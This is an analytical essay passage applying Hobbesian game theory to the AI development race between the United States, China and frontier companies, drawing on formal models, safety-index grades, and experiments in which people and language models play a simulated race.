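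China's government may need yet another argument. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Beijing has dismissed American warnings of extinction as "fearmongering" and worries more that people will use AI to tear society apart, which is close to Hobbes's own fear. The column recommends working together on threats both sides can agree on. A government that would never slow down for fear of rogue AI might slow down to prevent disorder.

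Persuasion could also make defeat less frightening. The reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* who brought up the resources of the universe also argued that a rival's victory would be less terrible if the rival shared many of your values. If losing were no worse than having nobody build the AI (L = 0, with the other parameters at their original values), the required trust would fall from 45 to 29 per cent. Credible promises about how a winner would treat the loser might therefore help, although the loser could not enforce them.

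Hobbes had two advantages that people trying to persuade the United States and China lack. His readers accepted a common authority, the Bible, which he could reinterpret for them, and he expected a sovereign to decide what the universities taught. He was also willing to wait for a new generation of students. Anyone making an argument about AI has to convince people who are already in charge, probably within a few years.

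## Mixed populations and a few reckless players

Persuasion may succeed with most players and fail with a few. The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game cannot represent this mixture because each gives every player the same ranking of outcomes. A model of a mixed population can represent it, and can also be used to estimate roughly how many of Hobbes's dominators it takes to make everyone race.

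### When a moderate meets a dominator

*Why We Can't All Just Get Along* (2002), by Graham Dodds and David Shoemaker, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which moderates have the payoffs of an assurance game and dominators have those of a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, A is a moderate and B is a dominator.

| Assurance dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
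| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

B does better by racing whatever A does. A would restrain if B did, but A can predict that B will race, so A races too and gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual restraint to this outcome. The two states that disagreed about the risk of an AI disaster, estimating it at 10 and 3 per cent, were in a game of this kind.

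A sovereign can treat the two players differently. If it deducts 1.5 points from B whenever B races, restraint becomes B's dominant strategy, and A will then hold back without any threat, provided A knows about B's penalty. Dodds and Shoemaker give the sovereign an informational role as well as a coercive one, and telling moderates that they are safe is clearly part of the informational role.

Moehler rejects the assurance dilemma in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*. According to Schaefer and Sohn, he objects that it covers only meetings between a moderate and an aggressor. They reply that the assurance game is just as narrow, because it covers only meetings between moderates. For Eggers, two moderates play an assurance game, two dominators play a prisoner's dilemma, and a mixed pair plays the assurance dilemma. That seems right, but a moderate who meets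 a stranger has to choose a move before knowing which game they are playing, so the choice depends on how common dominators are.

### How many dominators it takes

Suppose all the moderates in a population plan to restrain. A moderate will carry out the plan only if dominators are rare enough that the chance of the other player restraining meets the required trust. If we treat A's payoffs in the table as amounts, the required trust is one-half, so the moderates could keep the peace until dominators made up half the population. If being conquered were so much worse that S fell from 1 to −97, they could keep it only until dominators made up 1 per cent.

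Hun Chung's *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015) develops this kind of reasoning into a Bayesian game, in which players don't know each other's payoffs but choose the best move given the odds. As Schaefer and Sohn report, Chung proves that war is the only equilibrium if there are enough dominators, or if people value their lives highly enough.

They object to both conditions. Requiring many dominators conflicts with the order of Hobbes's argument, because he arrives at war before he mentions them. Hobbes also did not think people valued life above everything, since he wrote that its pains can lead them to count death among the goods. They add that someone who put unlimited value on survival would not take the slightest personal risk to help anyone, which is awkward for Chung, who wants to explain war without assuming that everyone is selfish.

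The second objection works only against the extreme case. For any given share of dominators, even 1 per cent, some finite fear of conquest is enough to start a war. But Chung's argument still requires some dominators, and the fewer there are, the more fearful everyone else has to be for war to start.

Peter Vanderschraaf's *War or peace?* (2006) gives a different explanation of war. Vanderschraaf thinks it unrealistic to assume that people in anarchy share so much knowledge about each other, so his players learn from experience over repeated meetings instead. Their payoffs vary from person to person, even within each type. Some populations settle into peace and others into war, depending on how they start, but even a small percentage of dominators can gradually drive everyone to war. Moderates learn to attack, and the moderates they attack learn to do the same.

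Schaefer and Sohn note that over a wide range of settings, peace in this model breaks down only if there are dominators. Dominators would not be necessary if moderates often attacked by accident. They also object that Hobbes wanted a proof, whereas a simulation only shows what happens under chosen settings. This is a fair criticism of the simulation as a reading of Hobbes, but it matters less for AI, where even a process that only usually ends in a race would be alarming.

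Schaefer and Sohn's own model allows any degree of modesty and claims to need no dominators at all.

| Model | Types of player | What players know | What brings war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderschraaf | Moderates and dominators, with varied payoffs | What they have learned from past meetings | Often a small share of dominators |
| Chung | One kind of moderate and one kind of dominator | How common each type is | Enough dominators, or a high enough value placed on life |
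| Schaefer and Sohn | A continuous range from very modest to very aggressive | How common each degree of modesty is, and that everyone is rational | A few players who always race, unless the others are modest enough |

### How trust unravels

In Schaefer and Sohn's example, the parameter α measures how modest a player is. With the payoffs given earlier, P − S is 1 + 3α and R − T is 3α − 1, so

required trust = (1 + 3α)/(6α) = 1/2 + 1/(6α)

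At an α of 1/3 this is 100 per cent, and below 1/3 no amount of trust is enough. Players know how α is distributed in the population but cannot see anyone else's α.

Suppose α is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Everyone can then restrain, because even the least modest player is willing to if everyone else does. Now extend the range down to 0.2. One player in six has an α below 1/3 and will always race, so at most 83 per cent of the population can restrain. That is too few for anyone with an α below 1/2 to restrain. Once those players race too, only 62.5 per cent are left, and even the most modest players need 67 per cent, so everyone races.

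The collapse happens even if the range extends only slightly below 1/3. If the range runs from 0.32 to 1, fewer than 2 per cent of players always race. The largest share of players who could show restraint starts at 98 per cent and falls to 96, 94, 91, 87, 82, 70 and 22 per cent, and finally to zero.

All this happens through reasoning alone, before any of the players have met. In Vanderschraaf's model a moderate has to suffer or at least see aggression, but in Schaefer and Sohn's model it is enough to know that a few aggressors exist and that other people can reason about them. Schaefer and Sohn compare the process to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. A few players who always race lower the average rate of restraint, just as a few bad cars lower the average quality of cars on sale.

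Restraint fails mostly because players can't see each other's α. In the population where α ranges from 0.2 to 1, no pair restrains when α is hidden. If it were visible, both players could safely restrain in about 69 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, those in which each has an α of at least 1/3.

Whether this produces war without dominators depends on how "dominator" is defined. A player with an α of 0.2 gets no pleasure from being ahead, but values racing alone at 2.4 and mutual restraint at only 2, and so attacks a peaceful neighbour for gain. Schaefer and Sohn call this player "marginally modest", whereas Chung and Vanderschraaf would count it as a dominator. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge this and reply that on the wider definition their model still needs very few dominators, and nobody has to meet one. But a player who would rather attack does not fit Hobbes's description of moderates,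 who would be glad to leave others alone if others left them alone.

### When the unravelling stops

A few racers do not always ruin cooperation. If every moderate had an α of 1, each would need at least two-thirds of the population to restrain, so all the moderates could keep restraining even if up to a third of the population always raced. A few racers would leave the share restraining well above that threshold, so no moderate would switch to racing. In the example where cooperation collapses, each group that starts racing brings the share restraining just below what another group needs.

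The range from 1/3 to 1 is also a borderline case. If α ran from 0.2 to 2, about 7 per cent of players would always race. Some of the more suspicious moderates would join them, but the process would stop with 83 per cent of the population still restraining. At that point, the least modest player still restraining, with an α of 1/2, would need exactly 83 per cent of the population to be restraining.

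Schaefer and Sohn recognise that a population can settle at a point like this. They describe the condition for total collapse as roughly that people are not too altruistic, and they think it is weak enough to suit Hobbes. It may be, but where the condition fails, their model allows either peace among most people or war among everyone. They criticise Moehler's assurance game for the same indeterminacy.

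The result also requires common knowledge that everyone is rational. With the range from 0.32 to 1, the argument for racing takes nine steps, and each player must expect the others to follow it. If everyone stopped reasoning after three steps, 94 per cent of the population would still choose restraint, and people would be better off than if everyone had followed all nine.

### A few developers facing one shared risk

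Unlike these populations, frontier developers are few and know a good deal about each other, which ought to help. But two careful developers cannot escape a disaster caused by a third, whereas two moderate neighbours can live in peace while dominators fight elsewhere.

This second difference can cancel the benefit of the first. If five developers were drawn from the population whose α ranges from 0.2 to 1, the chance that all of them had an α of at least 1/3 would be about 40 per cent. For nine developers, it would be 19 per cent. If a single racer were enough to make the rest race, these would be the chances of avoiding a race, even if everyone's α were public.

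Confidence about what rivals will do similarly shrinks as their number grows. The table gives the chance that every rival shows restraint, assuming they decide independently.

| Confidence in each rival | One rival | Four rivals | Eight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 92% |

But rivals may not decide independently. If the same law or investors influenced four rivals, they might all hold back or all race. A company that was 90 per cent confident that each rival would hold back could then be as much as 90 per cent confident that all four would. A public commitment by the whole industry might therefore reassure a cautious company more than separate promises would.

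A race can also spread among developers who know each other's intentions perfectly. Suppose developer A always races, while the other four each hold back unless too many rivals race. B tolerates no racing rivals, C tolerates one, D two and E three. A's racing makes B race. C then has two racing rivals, so it races too, followed by D and then E. Without A, the other four would all have held back.

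In that example B matters almost as much as A. If B could tolerate one racing rival, then B, C, D and E could all hold back while A raced, although all five might still race. B might become more tolerant if it realised that its own racing would add a great deal to the danger. It might also become more tolerant if A were too far behind to pose much danger, though a developer that is behind may also be more willing to take risks.

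### How much developers differ

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* provides some evidence of how widely safety practices vary. In July 2026 its expert panel graded nine companies and failed three: xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives scores of 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, the scale ran from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

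These scores measure practices, not motives. A company with poor practices may care little about the danger, or it may be a frightened moderate that has cut its safety work to keep up. A company may also score poorly because it discloses less than others. Fortune (2025) reported that the panel for the December 2025 edition used public material and survey answers, and that only five of the eight companies had submitted answers. A good rank does not imply much restraint either. In that edition, the three leading companies each got a D for "existential safety", which concerns the control of very powerful AI, and the other five got an F.

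DeepSeek and Mistral are also known for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Even a developer that isn't racing increases the number of people whose restraint matters when it releases such a model, because users can remove the safeguards. Another developer might trust DeepSeek but worry about what others would do with DeepSeek's models.

Some recent changes resemble the process in Vanderschraaf's model. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses and, like xAI and Mistral, sought defence partnerships. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers also found that the same four companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. They may have been following less cautious rivals, but growing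 demand from governments could explain the military work just as well, and a company might drop a pledge because it had come to think the danger smaller. Distinguishing imitation from a common cause would require knowing what the companies would have done if their rivals had kept their promises.

According to its 2026 summary, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* makes safety practices visible and comparable to put companies under reputational pressure. That pressure could work on a developer whose customers or staff care about safety, but the same publicity might confirm to a moderate that some rivals are as careless as it feared.

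### Whether stopping one player is enough

In the example with five developers, stopping A would be enough. E would then have at most three racing rivals, so it would hold back whatever they did. D could then be sure of having at most two, C at most one, and B none, so all four would hold back and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. A government that could shut down only one company might therefore end the race, as long as the others knew it had done so.

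Stopping the worst player achieves much less if the next one is nearly as bad. In Schaefer and Sohn's population where α ranges from 0.2 to 1, a sovereign would have to exclude everyone with an α below 1/3. If it excluded only the less modest half of them, the rest would still set off the same collapse. Even if it excluded them all, the peace would be fragile, because players with an α of 1/3 would need to be certain that everyone else would keep it.

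The safety index suggests that the worst player is not always the same company. Fortune listed Alibaba last in December 2025, but Alibaba was not among the three that failed in July 2026. Axios reports that over the same period Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Some of this movement may come from changes in the panel's grading. Still, a rule that every developer had to meet would be safer than excluding whichever one looked worst.

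Such a rule would also need to apply across borders. The three failing companies are based in three jurisdictions, so an American regulator that closed xAI would leave DeepSeek and Mistral in business. Closing DeepSeek or Mistral would not remove the open-weight models they had already released, though it could prevent the release of more capable ones.

Exclusion is even less useful between states. If one developer out of five is reckless, the other four can still cooperate without it, but if the United States or China is reckless, the other has no major rival left to cooperate with. It could try to slow the reckless state down, for instance by restricting its chip supply. But if it had mistaken a moderate for a reckless state, the restrictions might convince that rival it was facing a dominator.

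## Equality, leaders and followers

The players in Schaefer and Sohn's model have different goals but equal strength. Frontier developers differ in both goals and strength, as do the United States and China. Hobbes's argument assumes rough equality, so it might not hold if one developer or country had a large enough lead.

### Why Hobbes needs equality

Hobbes considers people equal mainly because even the weakest can kill the strongest. In chapter 14 he concludes that as long as everyone keeps a right to everything, nobody can be secure, "how strong or wise soever he be".

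This equality gives the strong a reason to want peace, because someone sure to win every fight would have no reason to give up anything. It also rules out the simplest route to order, in which the strongest person takes charge. In chapter 31, Hobbes says that if anyone had irresistible power, there would be no reason why that person should not rule everyone else, with or without their agreement, but he thinks only God has such power.

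Suppose that A's attacks always succeed and B's always fail. A has nothing to fear from B, and B gains nothing by striking first, so diffidence gives neither a reason to attack. If A wants to rule, B's best move is to submit, and the result is conquest instead of a war of all against all.

Hobbes regards conquest as a legitimate way to found a state. He calls the result a commonwealth by acquisition, and gives its ruler the same rights as a sovereign whom people have chosen. People accept either kind of ruler out of fear, whether of each other or of the conqueror, and Hobbes thinks they are equally bound. The duty to obey a conqueror comes from the promise the defeated make, not from the victory itself, so a captive kept in chains, who has promised nothing, may escape or even kill the captor.

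Hobbes's kings had no sovereign above them, but a state whose AI made it too powerful to resist could become sovereign over other states. That would end the race, though the loser might hate the terms. The winner would also have to control its AI, because Hobbes's conqueror earns obedience by protecting people, and there would be no such bargain with an AI that nobody controlled.

### Whether AI rivals are equal

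Dan Wang estimates that the United States is six to nine months ahead of China in AI. The two are still equal in Hobbes's sense, because each has nuclear weapons that could destroy the other. An AI lead would end that equality only if it let the leader prevent retaliation.

AI companies can overtake each other, though they cannot kill each other. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on key benchmarks. Many other projects are further behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

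A shared catastrophe makes rivals equal in another way, because a weaker developer whose systems were capable enough to be dangerous could destroy a stronger one by accident. This probably applies to the companies just behind the leader but not to most of the 72 programmes, though it will apply to more developers as the technology spreads.

How long a lead lasts matters as much as its size. RAND has modeled when a temporary technological lead becomes a lasting constraint on a rival. The model tracks gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and sometimes capital, because each gap can widen the others. Gan points out that a follower that makes its own discoveries catches up faster than one that mostly learns from the leader, so if China depends little on American progress, it could be a more equal rival than its lag in months suggests.

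### How much safety a leader can afford

Most later models of unequal racers build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that model, the winning team's safety determines the chance of disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that nothing goes wrong. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between teams. Complete enemies have an e of 1, so they get nothing from each other's success.

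Suppose that the teams can see each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ, while staying second is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stays second as long as es is no larger than Δ, which means the leader can afford a safety level of

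s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With complete enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e fell to 0.25, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.8. If the two best teams were exactly equal, neither could afford any safety and disaster would be certain.

In this model, equality between teams is as dangerous as Hobbes thought, and inequality makes the race safer. Adding teams increases the danger because the leader is then more likely to have a close rival. Information about rivals' capabilities also increases it, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its safety, while one that doesn't know may take fewer risks. This is another reason for inspectors to report only whether each side is complying, and not how capable its systems are.

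The result is so bleak partly because a team that loses to a complete enemy gets 0, the same payoff as if everyone had died. The follower therefore has nothing to lose by risking disaster.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues let disaster be worse than defeat. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a disaster costs C, which can be larger than 1. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses, which removes the danger but slows it down. The leader's capability advantage is Δ, and if both states make the same move, its chance of winning is

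1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant and σ is technological uncertainty. The larger σ is, the less the lead counts.

The 15 per cent comes from surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. But they were estimating the danger of advanced AI in general, whereas the figure in the model should measure only the danger that racing adds.

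The table extends the earlier results for two equal states to unequal ones, using the same equations with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Each entry is the range of C that produces the outcome.

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's chance if both make the same move | Preemption: both race | Trust: both pause or both race | Subversion: only the laggard races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
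| 0.1 | 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 95% | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

A joint pause becomes possible at a C of 1.6 if the states are equal and at 3.9 if one is far ahead, because a laggard with little hope of winning has little to lose by gambling. Until C reaches 8.9, however, equal states will pause only if they trust each other. If C is 5, two equal states could either pause or race, but a lead of just 0.1 would make the joint pause the only equilibrium.

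Roussel and colleagues say that the temptation to sprint peaks when states are evenly matched, but in their equations the worst case is slightly away from parity. A small lead makes the laggard desperate without making the leader feel secure. With a lead of about 0.13, both states race unless the harm from a disaster would exceed about 3.1, nearly twice the threshold for equal states.

Subversion needs a larger lead. Here are the payoffs when Δ is 0.2 and C is 2, with the leader's first in each cell.

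| Subversion | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing, whether or not the laggard races. It will probably win anyway, so racing mostly adds a risk of disaster. The laggard has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and races whether or not the leader does. By racing against a leader that has paused, it raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent and the chance of disaster from zero to nearly 6 per cent. As in chicken, one side holds back while the other races, but here the roles are fixed and bluffing would change nothing.

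This laggard would not pause even with proof that the leader had paused, but a share of the prize might persuade it to. In the example, the laggard would pause if the loser of a safe race got at least 35 per cent as much as the winner. The leader has room to offer a generous share, since the laggard gains only 0.09 by racing and the leader loses 0.37. The difficulty, as with any promise to share a strategic lead, is that the laggard would have to trust the leader to keep its promise after winning.

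Whether the leader pauses depends heavily on what pausing involves. In the example, a leader that pauses still has a 62 per cent chance of beating a rival that races. If pausing meant stopping completely, and the rival was then certain to win, the leader would get −0.3 from pausing and 0.45 from racing, so it would race too. A leader is more likely to pause if it can restart in time, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where it waits only until safety or its rival catches up.

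Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty, which they call σ, helps. Doubling σ to 0.2 turns the example into Safe Harmony. They present σ as doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence, but somebody always wins in their formula, so σ works more like luck. A state gains less by hurrying when the result depends more on luck.

Nobody knows how to convert a lead of six to nine months into a value of Δ. The leader's chance of winning is easier to think about, and in this version of the model Subversion becomes possible only when that chance is above about 79 per cent. American officials who put their chance at that level ought to prefer a pause, even if China kept going, if they thought losing control would be more than about 3.1 times as bad as winning would be good. At 88 per cent, the threshold falls to 1.4 times. The United States is not pausing, so its officials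 may be less sure of winning, less worried about disaster or unconvinced that a pause would leave them ahead.

### Dividing an industry among more racers

A government can change how equal companies are, for instance by allowing them to merge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that must divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to disaster when it arrives.

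There is also a critical number of companies above which the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for each company, but they race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a company would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Tan's two countries reason the same way, but here whether companies end up in that position depends on the number of rivals.

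Extra computing power always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety also depends on the critical number. In a small market, it can make AGI safer because companies have enough for both speed and safety, but in a crowded one it adds to the danger. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI less safe if the industry had already shrunk to two or three companies.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a company can sometimes gain by committing to a slower pace, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma would ignore the commitment, but these companies choose how much to spend on speed, so each can ease off a little when competitive pressure falls. The commitment has to be credible, and a company that can quietly move engineers from safety to speed will find it hard to convince anyone. A cautious public project could also lead private companies to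 slow down.

More rivals do not always mean more danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Everyone ends up at the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. Players become less reckless as their number grows, presumably because each has a smaller chance of the prize but faces the same threat. The harmful step is going from one player to two. In the later paper, adding companies also leaves each with fewer resources for safety, which may explain its different result.

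Both papers favour a single developer on safety grounds, which is roughly Hobbes's case for a single ruler. A government could still restrain a merged company, but nobody would be left to restrain a state that absorbed its rivals' AI projects.

### People in a laboratory race

These models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and had each play a company in a technological race. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

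Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But the winner, unlike the loser, might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development.

The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that their taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would help to explain their choices. But people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and their choices in the gambling task did not predict their choices in the game.

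The 10 per cent group, which was added later, played unsafely 64 per cent of the time. This suggests that people did respond to the risk, but the groups played months apart and differed in composition. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Once the analysis controls for such differences and for the course of the race, the effect of the risk level is no longer statistically significant.

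The main positive findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the other player's previous choice. Among players who had chosen safe development in the previous round, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had been unsafe in that round. This fits Hobbes's account of distrust spreading between people, though it could also be retaliation.

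The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play than those who were ahead. This result is barely statistically significant, and stops being significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe, those who were behind were slightly less likely to do so again than those who were ahead. Falling behind may make cautious people less cautious, but the experiment doesn't show that it has the same effect on everyone.

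Some of the unsafe play was also good strategy. If both players had to choose one move for an entire nine-round race, the payoffs at the 60 per cent level would be R = 59, T = 48.6, P = 27.2 and S = 5.4, an assurance game with a required trust of about 68 per cent. At 90 per cent the required trust would fall to 3 per cent. But players started level and could change their moves every round, so a single unsafe round could win the whole prize against a rival who always played safe. Even at the highest level, that round would carry a 10 per cent chance of a setback but have an expected payoff of 99, against 59 for a tie. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, too, the slightest extra haste decides a race between equals.

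### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came closest to the human figure of 56 per cent, and three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

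People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the people, while most of the models kept to a few. A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, whereas GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafely in 20 per cent of rounds when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. That resembles the human fear of falling behind, but the order reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk. Pham and colleagues suspect it reversed because unsafe play puts a player in the lead. Describing the executive as very bold instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, a far larger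 effect than people's measured taste for risk had.

These results are a poor guide to how AI systems would advise a government in a real race. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They did not give the seven models in the main comparison the same test, so some of those models' apparent strategies may be mistakes.

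### Private risk and shared catastrophe

In both experiments, a reckless player can keep the rival from winning the prize but can never cause the rival a setback. A player who is far behind loses nothing by playing unsafely, because only winners face the risk. In the race that Roussel and colleagues describe, the winner's disaster harms the loser as much as the winner, so each side has reason to fear the other's carelessness as well as its success.

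The experiments are closer to a race in which developers pay for their own accidents. Tan argues that well-designed private liability would deter unsafe deployment, even if the worst outcome was human extinction. The human players risked losing everything they had earned and still chose unsafe development more than half the time. But this is weak evidence against liability, because they had only a few pounds at stake and one unsafe round added little to the risk.

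Sharing the risk might make people more careful, because a player who was losing would still have something to protect. Or they might reason like Dziuda's companies and race because a rival's mistake could ruin them anyway. Wiping out both players' earnings after a setback would not show which, because the loser in this game typically has only a handful of points to lose. The experimenter would have to give both players a substantial sum before the race, though one small enough for an ethics committee to approve, and let a disaster by either player wipe out both sums. Choices against a rival known to be racing would then show whether people prefer falling behind to doubling the danger, the preference that distinguishes chicken from the other games.

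## What words and conduct reveal about the players' payoffs

Real rivals have to infer each other's payoffs from what they say and do, whereas experimenters can set the payoffs themselves. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower development, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own work, and the American and Chinese governments responded. Most of this evidence fits more than one game, and the words are harder to interpret than the conduct.

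### Why a call for restraint proves little

Suppose player A in the first assurance game (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1) tells B that it will hold back. If A means it, A wants B to hold back too, because A then gets 4 instead of 1. If A secretly plans to race, it still wants B to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. A would say the same thing in either case, so B learns nothing from the message.

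The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). He concludes that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000).

The argument depends on T being higher than P, meaning that a racer does better when its rival is restrained than when its rival also races. This is always true in both the RAND model and Papenhausen's, and it is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, so a player in either game has a reason to call for mutual restraint. If a player that planned to race wanted its rival to race too, it would have no reason to promise restraint falsely.

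Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would work anyway. One possible reason is that A may not have chosen its move yet, and making a promise can give it a reason to follow through. If A expects B to believe the promise, A does better by keeping it (4) than by breaking it (3). Charness tested this with one-way messages. People usually reached the better outcome when the sender wrote the message before choosing a move, but messages made little difference when the sender had already chosen.

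Charness's players knew they were in an assurance game, whereas AI rivals don't know each other's payoffs. A player with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma would race even if its rival believed its promise not to. So talk can help two players who both prefer shared restraint to settle on it, but it is much less useful for finding out whether they have that preference.

A statement is informative if one kind of player is more likely to make it than another. Suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to have the payoffs of an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. If both kinds of rival always call for restraint, the company learns nothing from the call. If rivals with prisoner's dilemma payoffs call for restraint half as often as those with assurance game payoffs, hearing the call raises the probability that the rival has assurance game payoffs to two-thirds.

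Public calls for restraint can be expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that AI shares fell in the week after the September calls, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. But the fall would have cost an insincere company about as much as a sincere one, so it did little to show which companies were sincere.

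### Conduct that would separate the games

Conduct is more revealing, because the games recommend different moves. The table assumes a single round.

| What the player does | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes binding restraint for both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holds back although its rival will race | No | No | Yes | No |
| Holds back once its rival has done so | No | Yes | No | No |

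Proposing an agreement is evidence against deadlock only if the agreement would be binding, because a player in deadlock would gladly sign one that it could break while its rival kept it.

Unilateral restraint does not by itself show that the players are in an assurance game. In that game, a player holds back alone only if it expects its rival to follow. If it holds back even though it is sure its rival will race, that suggests a game of chicken, or a danger so great that restraint is the dominant strategy. Restraint is also informative only if the player gives something up, since a company that delays a product nobody would buy reveals nothing about its payoffs.

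Accepting inspection is a sign of good faith if the player has made a promise that inspectors could catch it breaking. A company that has made no such promise gives up only some secrecy by letting inspectors watch it race. Even a player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs might welcome mutual inspection, because it could make a threat of retaliation credible and so turn mutual racing into mutual restraint.

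The best test is how a player behaves after its rival has visibly held back, because the player is then choosing between racing alone (T) and mutual restraint (R). Even this test is less clear when the game is repeated, since a player that would prefer to race alone may hold back for fear of what its rival will do next.

### The calls for a slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause on the condition that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stop on the same terms (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic argued that one company could stop immediately but would achieve much less, because a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in *What's Happening Now*).

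This is almost exactly Hobbes's second law, under which people give up their right to everything if others will too. It fits an assurance game, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma, because players in that game would welcome a binding agreement. It counts against deadlock. It also counts against chicken and against restraint being dominant, because in either case Anthropic would have had reason to stop even if its rivals didn't.

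*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That implies that each would rather race along with the others than hold back alone (P > S), which rules out only chicken and dominant restraint. It also says that society may need to buy time, which suggests that its signatories would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing if the danger grew. It does not say whether a company would rather race alone than share in restraint.

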